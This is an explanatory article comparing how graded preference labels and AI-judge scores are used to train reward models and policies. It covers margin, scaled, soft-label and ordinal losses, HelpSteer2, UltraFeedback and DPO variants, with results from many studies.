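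Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, across more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers said this took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better response. A second theorem shows that enough of these labels always identify the best available model if the amounts accurately reflect what each improvement is worth. That is a strong assumption because the labellers never paid any money.

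The researchers tested this idea on models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to judge which model was better overall. Training with the amounts chose the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training with binary preferences. The two methods chose different models in only 48 cases. In those, training with the amounts chose the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for binary preferences. Binary preferences were therefore usually enough, but the amounts helped greatly when the methods disagreed. The same labellers stated the amounts and judged the models, so the test shows that their answers were consistent, not that other people would agree with them.

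### Finer labels as less noisy votes

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) assign each graded label a number from 0 to 1 and assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. They suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. The table shows labels that satisfy the assumption on three scales:

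| Labels allowed | Labels given for this pair | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 (80% of the time), 0 (20%) | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.01 |

The average is 0.8 in each row, but a single label is usually closer to it on the finer scales. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this benefit using Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee that a model will perform as well on new data as on its training data. Under their assumption, the complexity is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones. The theorem is only about this guarantee, so graded labels won't necessarily give higher accuracy in every experiment.

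They then trained small reward models on labels with different numbers of levels and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. On new pairs from the same dataset as the training data, the differences were at most about half a percentage point. The researchers generated every label from a larger reward model's probabilities in a way that satisfied their theorem's assumption. A real judge that labels too many pairs "much better" would violate that assumption, and the theorem would no longer apply.

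Even a perfect label of this kind does not record how much people care. In the example with 100 people, the average label would be 0.6 in A's favour whether the 40 who chose B preferred it slightly or strongly. A developer who asks for graded preferences should therefore say whether they mean the share of people who would agree or the size of the improvement.

### When comparisons beat scores

Scores would seem to be at least as informative as comparisons, because anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, showed that this reasoning fails for people. They gave seven tasks to 100 online workers each and assigned every worker at random to compare items or to give each a number. To measure errors in the same way for both groups, they converted the numbers into comparisons:

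| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
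| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

For the taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, the error is the rate at which workers disagreed. Comparing was faster and more accurate on every task. This is probably because people do not compare two things by first giving each a number, so a direct comparison avoids some of the errors they make when assigning numbers.

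A comparison still contains less information than an accurate score, so Shah and colleagues also worked out which method gives better final estimates. With n labels for d items, the average squared error for scores is dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the errors in a single score. The error for comparisons is also proportional to d/n, with an extra factor for the information lost. Comparisons therefore give better estimates when their errors are small enough, and collecting more labels of both kinds does not change which method is better.

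Estimates from five workers fitted this prediction. For distances between cities, where scores were much noisier, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two error rates were closer, scores had a slightly lower error, at 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons gave a better ranking on all three tasks tested this way. But the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the error, so they did not test whether comparisons could recover the level.

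An AI judge's errors may follow a different pattern from a human's, and the conflicts between its scores and its comparisons show that neither protocol is always better. Shah and colleagues' advice to try both on a small sample with known answers before choosing still applies. A graded preference is a useful compromise because the judge sees both responses together and can still indicate how much they differ.

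### What a 4 means on different prompts

A judge's 4 for a poem need not mean the same as its 4 for a medical answer, which is a common objection to scores. If the judge gives every poem an extra point, only b(x) changes in the formula r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), and the scores still favour the same policy. Stretching or compressing the scale for some prompts does cause harm, because the multiplier a is then no longer the same for all of them.

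Suppose a judge uses the whole scale from 1 to 5 for poems but gives medical answers only a 3 or a 4. One policy improves a poem from 2 to 4, and another replaces dangerous medical advice with safe advice, raising the score from 3 to 4. The first policy gains 2 points and the second gains only 1. Adding a point to every medical score would not change these gains, but stretching the medical scores to cover the whole scale would.

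In the GPT-5 scores that Landesberg studied, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance, compared with 81% in the reference labels. The scores were compressed among responses to the same prompt, where a 10-point difference in the reference labels corresponded to a difference of only about 1.8 points in GPT-5's scores. Equal compression on every prompt would do no harm by itself, but the 1.8-point figure is an average and doesn't show whether the compression was equal.

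Some training methods discard the size of the differences between scores. GRPO subtracts the mean from the rewards for each prompt and divides by their standard deviation, so scores of 5 and 1 for one pair of answers and 4 and 3 for another both become +1 and −1. *GOPO* (2026) goes further and uses only the ranks, on the grounds that there is no good reason to trust the magnitudes of rewards from a model trained on comparisons. Graded labels can help a policy make trade-offs between prompts only if the training method preserves the size of the differences between grades.

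Developers also have to assign a number to a label such as "much better" before a reward model can learn from it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) raises the question of whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one. Developers have to decide this when they choose a loss function.

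## How are graded labels used to train a reward model?

A reward model outputs one number per response, so a label such as "much better" can affect it only through the loss, the formula that sets the penalty for each prediction during training. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers most commonly discard the grade and keep only which response won, and that no method for using the strength of a preference has become standard.

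Developers who do use grades have five main losses to choose from. In the formulas below, d is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other one. The plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores grades, is

−log σ(d)

### Regression on scores

Regression learns from scores and needs no pairs. For a response with reward r and score s, the penalty is

(r − s)²

Suppose a judge gives two answers scores of 4 and 1, and the reward model currently gives them 2.5 and 2.0. The squared errors are 2.25 and 1.00, and regression training pushes the first reward up toward 4 and the second down toward 1. If the rewards were 3.5 and 3.0, the gap between them would be the same, but the squared errors would be 0.25 and 4.00. The reward model therefore learns the score of each response as well as the gap between them, so a developer can use it to discard every response with a reward below 3.

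The reward model also has to learn quirks in how the judge grades, such as giving every poem an extra point. A squared-error loss treats the steps between grades as equal, which they may not be.

### Margins, scaling and soft labels

Three other methods keep the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust it for the strength of each preference. The developer has to choose a number for each grade, such as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

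The margin loss subtracts this number, m, from the gap:

−log σ(d − m)

With a margin of 3, a score gap of 3 gets the same penalty as a gap of 0 under the plain loss. When the preference is strong, the reward model therefore has to score the two responses further apart to get a low penalty.

The scaled loss multiplies the penalty instead:

−m log σ(d)

A strength of 3 has the same effect as putting the pair in the dataset three times. This loss penalizes mistakes on strong preferences more heavily, but it doesn't set a target for the gap between the two responses' scores.

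The soft-label method turns each grade into a probability q and uses the formula that Bai and colleagues used for a judge's probabilities:

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four grades. For a label q, the penalty is smallest when the reward gap d equals ln(q / (1 − q)), so the target gap for a label of 0.95 is 2.94. Unlike the margin and scaled losses, this loss stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. But using it means assuming that "much better" describes how many people would agree.

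### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

Ordinal regression learns from the data how large a gap each grade stands for. *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies it to seven grades, from "much worse" through "no difference" to "much better". Six thresholds divide the possible gaps into seven intervals, one per grade, and the probability of a grade is

σ(t_upper − d) − σ(t_lower − d)

where t_upper and t_lower are the thresholds on either side of its interval. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label.

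Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the gap is 0.5. The model then predicts "much better" with probability 7.6%, "better" with 19.3%, "slightly better" with 23.1% and "no difference" with 23.1%. The remaining 26.9% goes to the three grades that favour the other response.

For a "slightly better" label, the penalty is smallest at a gap of 1, halfway between its thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5. Training therefore narrows a gap wider than 1, which the margin and scaled losses never do. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so widening the gap always lowers its penalty.

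If the model has put every training pair in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss without changing which grade it predicts as most likely for any pair. The rewards and thresholds would therefore keep growing during training, so the researchers added a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. Their most successful version also made the thresholds symmetric around zero, which left only three to learn.

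### One pair under each loss

Suppose a label says that one response is much better than the other (strength 3), but the reward model scores it only 0.5 higher. The table shows the penalty under each pairwise loss. The pull is the size of the penalty's slope, which determines how strongly training widens the gap.

| Loss | Penalty | Pull | Gap with the smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.47 | 0.38 | None, wider is always better |
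| Margin of 3 | 2.58 | 0.92 | None, wider is always better |
| Scaled by 3 | 1.42 | 1.13 | None, wider is always better |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.94 |
| Ordinal, top threshold at 3 | 2.58 | 0.92 | None, wider is always better |

The margin loss gives a larger penalty than the scaled loss but a smaller gradient, so comparing penalties alone is misleading. The margin and ordinal rows match because "much better" has only a lower threshold, and with one threshold the ordinal formula reduces to the margin loss. The two losses differ for weaker grades.

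The choice of loss can also change which response wins when raters disagree. In the earlier example of 100 people, 60 preferred A slightly and 40 preferred B strongly. If the reward model could fit this pair perfectly, using the numbers above for each grade, it would reach these results:

| Loss | Higher reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | A | 0.41 |
| Margin | A | 0.40 |
| Soft label | B | 0.12 |
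| Ordinal | B | 0.51 |
| Scaled | B | 0.69 |

The margin loss caps each label's pull at 1, however strong the preference, so the 60 people still outweigh the 40. Under the scaled loss, a label of strength 3 can pull up to three times as hard as a label of strength 1, so the 40 can outweigh the 60.

### The margin in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Most of the published evidence on these losses comes from human grades, and AI grades may contain different errors. The best-known example is *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, which introduced the margin loss. Annotators compared two responses at a time and rated the winner significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons. It tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, and a smaller set from 1 down to 0.

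The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs whose responses clearly differed, which were already the easiest. The final model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in Meta's helpfulness test, but on only 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better" pairs. Meta thought accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the policy.

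A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had removed the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. A plausible reason is that in a large dataset, disagreement between the labels of similar pairs already shows how large the gap between two responses is, so an explicit grade adds less. Meta also filtered out pairs with similar responses, so the size of the difference could still affect which pairs were used for training. Meta's result is weak evidence for a developer with only a few thousand pairs.

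### A matched comparison on HelpSteer2

Comparing the losses fairly requires scores and graded preferences for the same responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) provided both by adding preferences to NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, which already had human scores from 0 to 4 for the responses. For each pair of responses, three to five annotators chose among seven options. They could rate either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or mark both as invalid. They could not declare a tie.

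The instructions defined each grade by a kind of difference between the responses. "Slightly better" meant a matter of taste or a small difference in clarity or formatting, when both responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. "Much better" applied when, for example, one response was correct and the other was not. An AI judge's prompt could include similar definitions, which would give its grades a clearer meaning than the labels alone.

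Agreement between the annotators was initially moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those labels were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They also removed the 22% of pairs whose average label rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878. Because the labels were selected for agreement, the final figure doesn't mean that people usually agree this well on the strength of a preference.

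The 6,766 training pairs that remained were enough to train reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B. Some started from the ordinary language model, and others from a reward model already trained by regression on the helpfulness scores. Their results on RewardBench were:

| Method | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
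| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% | |
| Written justification, then a verdict | 88.1% | |
| Verdict only | 90.0% | |

Scaling the loss by preference strength did better than the plain loss, while adding a margin gave no overall gain. The margin model scored 4.1 points higher than the plain model on safety but 3.1 points lower on reasoning.

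Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss penalises correct predictions too heavily. For a pair labelled "much better", if the reward model scores the preferred response higher by 1, the margin penalty is 2.13 and the scaled penalty is 0.94. If it scores the other response higher by 3, the margin penalty is 6.00 and the scaled penalty is 9.15. Scaling also gives more weight to strong preferences, on which annotators probably make fewer mistakes.

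Combining regression with the scaled loss gave the best result, 93.7%. The gain seems to come from the extra information in the preferences. When the researchers replaced the preferences with pairs made from the helpfulness scores, the result fell to 92.9%, no better than regression alone. This fits the earlier finding that people often prefer one of two responses with equal scores.

The order of training mattered too. A regression model that started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model reached only 92.2%. The researchers attribute this to the difference in scale. Rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model ran from about −33 to 3, while the scores ran from 0 to 4.

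Filtering the labels helped about as much as the choice of loss. Keeping pairs whose labels were widely spread lowered the combined model's accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%, and also using every annotator's label lowered it to 92.3%. These differences are small, and the researchers chose the best of several saved versions of each model by RewardBench score, so a one-point gap could partly reflect that selection.

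The low score for written justifications is less relevant now. The models that received it learned to imitate explanations written by people. Song and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train judges that wrote their own critiques, and these judges beat a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same pairs.

### Do learned thresholds do better?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares ordinal regression with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. It uses three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives their average scores on RewardBench, with the symmetric version of ordinal regression in the last column:

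| Training data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

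On RewardBench, ordinal regression beat all three simpler losses (margin, scaling and soft labels) in three of the six settings. With Mistral, it lost to scaling on both datasets, and with Zephyr on HelpSteer2, it lost to scaling and soft labels. It had the highest average, 78.5%, followed by scaling at 76.8%. On RM-Bench, it beat all three in four settings and lost to the margin loss in the other two.

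It is probably a good default, but the evidence for it is not strong. The researchers trained with a single random seed, and the methods' rankings changed a lot between settings. For example, the soft-label loss came last with Llama on HelpSteer2 but first with Zephyr on the same data. The main comparison also leaves out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so it does not show how much any of these methods gains from the grades.

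A separate test, using Llama and HelpSteer2, does include the plain loss. The plain reward model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs and the ordinal one misranked 282, a reduction of 35%. The researchers also report that the average gap in favour of the wrong response fell by 87%, from 3.827 to 0.501.

The 87% figure is much less informative than the 35% reduction in wrong rankings, because it depends on the scale of the rewards, and the two reward models may use different scales. The paper's experiments show that the penalty on large thresholds also limits the rewards in the ordinal model, and nothing similar limits them in the plain one. Dividing every reward from the plain model by 7.6 would reduce its average error to about 0.50 without changing any ranking, so the count of wrong rankings would stay the same. A fair comparison of the errors would divide each model's errors by the typical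 size of its own reward gaps.

### Predicting the strength of a preference

Ordinal regression can also predict the grade itself. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 predicted the exact grade for about 55% of its validation pairs and came within one level for about 85%. Another Llama model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of the 448 pairs in the HelpSteer2 test set and came within one level for 72.5%. The models and datasets differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the 85% may not be typical.

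In the full HelpSteer2 preference data, about 22% of pairs had an average label of "no difference" and another 33% had a slight preference. If the test set has the same mix, a model that always answered "no difference" would be within one level on about 55% of pairs, which makes even 72.5% less impressive than it sounds.

The researchers also fitted thresholds to the margin, scaled and soft-label models after training, to check whether the thresholds needed to be learned together with the rewards. These models came within one level on only 37% to 49% of the test pairs, so they would have done worse than the constant answer. They probably overfitted, because they were trained for five passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues had found that Bradley-Terry models overfit the HelpSteer2 preferences after more than one. The result is weak evidence that the thresholds and rewards must be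 learned together.

Another experiment suggests that the exact grade matters little for ranking responses. The researchers moved every label one level up or down at random, and the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. A shift of one level can turn "slightly better" into "no difference", but it can't reverse a preference. A developer whose judge reliably picks the better response but often confuses neighbouring grades may therefore lose little accuracy by training on the grades.

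### Learning from users' reactions

Ordinal regression also works on single responses. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used it to train a reward model on WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and language models. The grades came from users' follow-up messages, which an open model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted into five levels, from rejecting the response to being clearly satisfied with it. Dropping the neutral level left about 186,000 responses with grades from 1 to 4.

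Their reward model predicts three probabilities for each response: that its grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 2.7. For a response with an actual grade of 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, so the penalty is

−log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.8 ≈ 0.84

Because each grade applies to a single response, the rewards can be compared across prompts. On held-out WildChat conversations, the reward model separated well-received responses from badly received ones much better than several Bradley-Terry reward models. However, the test favoured this model because the test labels came from the same source as its training labels and were produced by a similar procedure.

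Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style is misleading, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight earlier reward models. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, below the best earlier model's 95.1%. Peng and colleagues also used it to choose pairs for DPO while a Llama policy was training. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when they used ArmoRM, an earlier reward model.

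None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the loss, because the earlier reward models also had different training data and base models. Label quality clearly mattered. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, and gpt-oss-120b found and corrected the labels in 572 such cases. Without those corrections, the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy on pairs where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

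WildReward falls between human and AI grading because a language model turned users' reactions into grades. User satisfaction also differs from quality, since a user may be happy with a wrong answer.

### Grades from an AI judge

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests AI grades more directly. Its reward model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9. Training, which needs only binary preferences, raises the probability that a score drawn at random for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other response. This probability is calculated the same way as the 0.67 in the earlier example of two distributions over scores.

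The researchers then added a grade for each response: bad, normal or good. The training target changed so that good responses should score from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3. For general data, GPT-4o rated each response on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and a program converted the average into a grade. People then checked answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, and marked the wrong ones as bad. The table shows how the grades changed accuracy, in percentage points:

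| Parameters | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −1.6 | +1.2 | +1.1 | −1.4 |
| 14 billion | −2.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| 32 billion | −2.4 | +0.7 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| 72 billion | −0.2 | +0.2 | +2.1 | +0.7 |

PPE and RMB are two other benchmarks for reward models. At every size, the grades raised scores on both parts of PPE but lowered them on RewardBench, and the overall average barely changed. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's grades were unreliable on subjective tasks, where nobody could check them.

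The detailed results do not fit this explanation well. Nearly all of the loss on RewardBench was in the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and coding, and people had corrected the grades in those areas. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 88.4% on reasoning but rose slightly on difficult chat questions. Yet the same model improved on the mathematics questions in PPE, so the cause remains unclear.

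Human grades gave more consistent gains. Six experts graded role-play dialogues, and a grade counted only if at least two of them agreed on it. Adding these grades raised the 7-billion-parameter model's overall score on a role-play test from 64.3% to 65.4%, and from 68.1% to 70.2% when the training data also included general preferences without grades. The kind of data changed along with the source of the grades, so the greater consistency may not be due to human grading. The role-play test also measured whether the top-scoring response was good and the lowest-scoring one bad, so it directly rewarded learning the grades.

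The same paper describes a reward model called INF-ORM, whose developers had GPT-4o grade the strength of each preference. They gave "slightly better" a value of 1, "better" 3 and "much better" 10. They call these values margins, but the formula multiplies the penalty by them, so it is the scaled loss. INF-ORM scored 95.1% on RewardBench, the highest in Peng and colleagues' comparison. This shows that a strong reward model can be trained with AI grades, but there was no matched version trained on binary labels to show whether the grades helped.

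The gains that Liu, Pan and colleagues found with five-level AI labels do not settle the question either, because those labels were not an ordinary judge's grades. A developer can test a judge's grades by training two reward models on the same pairs, one with the grades and one with only the winners, and comparing both models' predictions with human labels on new pairs. The developer could then train a third model with the grades randomly shuffled among the pairs and the winners unchanged, to see whether any gain comes from the judge's grades or only from the change in loss function.

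## How are AI labels used to train the language model itself?

A developer can train a policy on AI labels in two main ways. One is to label a fixed set of responses, turn the scores into pairs, and train on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other is reinforcement learning, in which the judge scores new responses that the policy generates during training. DPO is simpler, but its basic form uses only which of two responses scored higher, so it discards most of the detail in the judge's scores.

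### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences. The policy should earn a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model, normally the model it was before this stage of training. A number β sets the price of moving away. This goal has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities for the prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

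r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. Every policy therefore implies a set of rewards. Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for two responses to one prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

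−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. The expression inside σ is the gap between their implicit rewards, and training widens it by changing the policy's own probabilities.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the gap is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the gap becomes 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14 and the penalty falls to 0.63. A gap of 1 would require the ratio of the two probabilities to change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. For a response of 200 tokens, that is a change of only about 5% per token.

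The penalty would also fall to 0.63 if the preferred response became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that methods based on pairs often lower both probabilities like this. The lost probability must move to other responses, which can include ones that are not in the data and that no judge has seen.

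### UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early source of AI scores for DPO. It contains responses to 63,967 instructions, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool included strong and weak models from the same family, so that a family's style would not always go with good answers. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received the four responses together, with a description of each score, and gave a reason for each rating. In a separate step, it assessed each response alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

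In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned the scores into binary preferences. They took the response with the highest mean score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, which gave more varied and more difficult pairs than always using the worst. If the mean scores are 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 1.5, the response scoring 4.5 may be paired with any of the other three, and DPO treats all of these pairs alike regardless of the gap in scores. Training took a few hours and used no human labels. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human preferences.

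The annotation company Argilla then found hundreds of responses in the data with very negative critiques but the highest possible overall score. It reports that Zephyr's pairs came from these overall scores. Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the mean of the four aspect scores instead, which changed the preferred response for about half of the instructions. It then trained a new policy, Notus, with the same recipe. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against Zephyr's 7.34.

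Surprisingly, changing so many labels made very little difference. Many of the changes probably involved responses of similar quality, but the benchmarks may also not have been sensitive enough to detect an improvement. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that MT-Bench scores varied too much across three repeated runs to distinguish two training sets that could be distinguished with a more direct measure.

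Reducing several scores to one winner also decides which score prevails when they conflict. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other AI judges. Two general reward models agreed with the binary labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained only on safety agreed on 45.2%, slightly below chance. The labels seem to favour helpfulness when it conflicts with safety. The evidence is modest because many instructions don't involve safety and the safety scorer makes errors. Still, a developer who keeps the separate scores can reweight them later, without the relabelling that would be needed if only the winners were kept.

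### The cost of filtering

Developers who distrust judgments between similarly scored answers can discard those pairs. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinRegQA-EU*, using questions that firms had asked two European financial regulators. Two models with 70 billion parameters each answered every question. Three judges from different model families scored both answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and citations, using the regulator's official answer as a reference. The researchers kept a pair only if all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one judge's average scores for the two answers differed by 1.5 points or more.

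| Filter | Questions left | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,134 | 100% |
| All three judges prefer the same answer | 858 | 40.2% |
| At least one judge also gives a gap of 1.5 or more | 359 | 16.8% |

Each question required six judgements, which came to about 36 judgements for every pair that survived the filter. The filter also changed the mix of the data. Llama-3.3-70B had written the preferred answer in 286 of the 359 pairs, so a policy could lower its loss partly by learning Llama's style.

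The researchers widened the gaps further by inserting errors into the rejected answers, such as the wrong law or an invented citation, and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. DPO raised its average judge score by only 0.113 points on the 5-point scale, while simply imitating the preferred answers raised it by 0.322. However, imitation made the citations worse, as measured by a program that compared them with the official ones. Their F1, which is 1 when a model gives all the right citations and no wrong ones, fell from 0.245 to 0.181 after imitation and to 0.229 after DPO.

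No policy was trained on the unfiltered pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether the strict filter was worth using. The dataset had only 359 examples, and its size may explain DPO's small gain as much as the quality of the labels does.

### Do wide gaps make better pairs?

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three training sets of 5,000 pairs each. The judge's scores for the two responses in a pair differed by at least 3 in the first set, by 2 in the second and by 1 in the third. Policies trained on the widest gaps consistently did best. The proposed reason is that a judge's occasional mistake can easily reverse a gap of 1 but rarely a gap of 3.

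The pair of responses with the widest gap in scores isn't necessarily the best to train on, though. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest, the lowest, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, for each of four starting models.

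Pairing responses two standard deviations above the mean with responses two below it worked best in most cases. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Pairing responses two standard deviations above the mean with responses one above it gave 34.6%. The pairs of highest and lowest responses had the lowest training loss of the six sets compared, which suggests that they were too easy and that the policy overfitted to them.

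The narrow pairing may have done poorly for two reasons. The gap between its responses was small, and its rejected response was better than most of what the model writes, so training pushed the model away from good answers. Xiao and colleagues recommend preferring the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. In a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position of the rejected response may matter less than the results for the 21 pairings suggest.

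A wide gap also doesn't guarantee that the preferred response is good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that this is a serious problem because the DPO loss doesn't directly raise the probability of high-reward responses that are missing from the data. Developers who filter for clear preferences should therefore check that enough of the preferred responses are good.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with small gaps, but it measures the gap in the policy's implicit rewards, not in the judge's scores, so its advice need not conflict with the case for wide gaps. The strength of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to σ(−d), where d is the implicit gap. This factor is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and about 0.05 at a gap of 3, so training on a pair that the policy already separates widely has little effect. A developer can follow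 both recommendations by choosing pairs with a large gap in the judge's scores and a small gap in the policy's implicit rewards.

That reading is also unsettled. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves a bound under which training converges faster when the rewards and the policy's probabilities both differ widely and in the same direction. Fast convergence is a different aim from learning as much as possible from each pair, which may explain the disagreement.

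### Keeping the size of the gap

Instead of using the gap only to choose pairs, a developer can build it into the loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ from the implicit gap d:

−log σ(d − Δ)

The offset grows with the difference between the two scores, and a multiplier sets its strength. This applies the reward-model margin loss to the policy itself.

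Amini and colleagues tested the offset by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. They compared models on reward and on distance from the starting model, and looked for those that no other model beat on both. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these models had been trained with an offset, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% had. The offset also gave a higher average win rate on summaries, where people provided the scores. The advantage was clearest when pairs were scarce, which fits Meta's experience with the margin loss. However, GPT-2 is a very old model, and the reward for the film reviews came from a sentiment classifier, which is far simpler than a judge of general quality.

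Like the margin loss, an offset sets no upper limit on the gap. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a method from NVIDIA, instead gives each pair a target gap, which is the judge's gap multiplied by a constant η. It penalises the distance between the policy's implicit gap and this target. If η is 1, scores of 4 and 3 set a target of 1, and scores of 4 and 1 set a target of 3. Once the policy reaches the target, widening the gap further raises the penalty. Sun and colleagues show that ordinary DPO is the special case in which every target is infinite.

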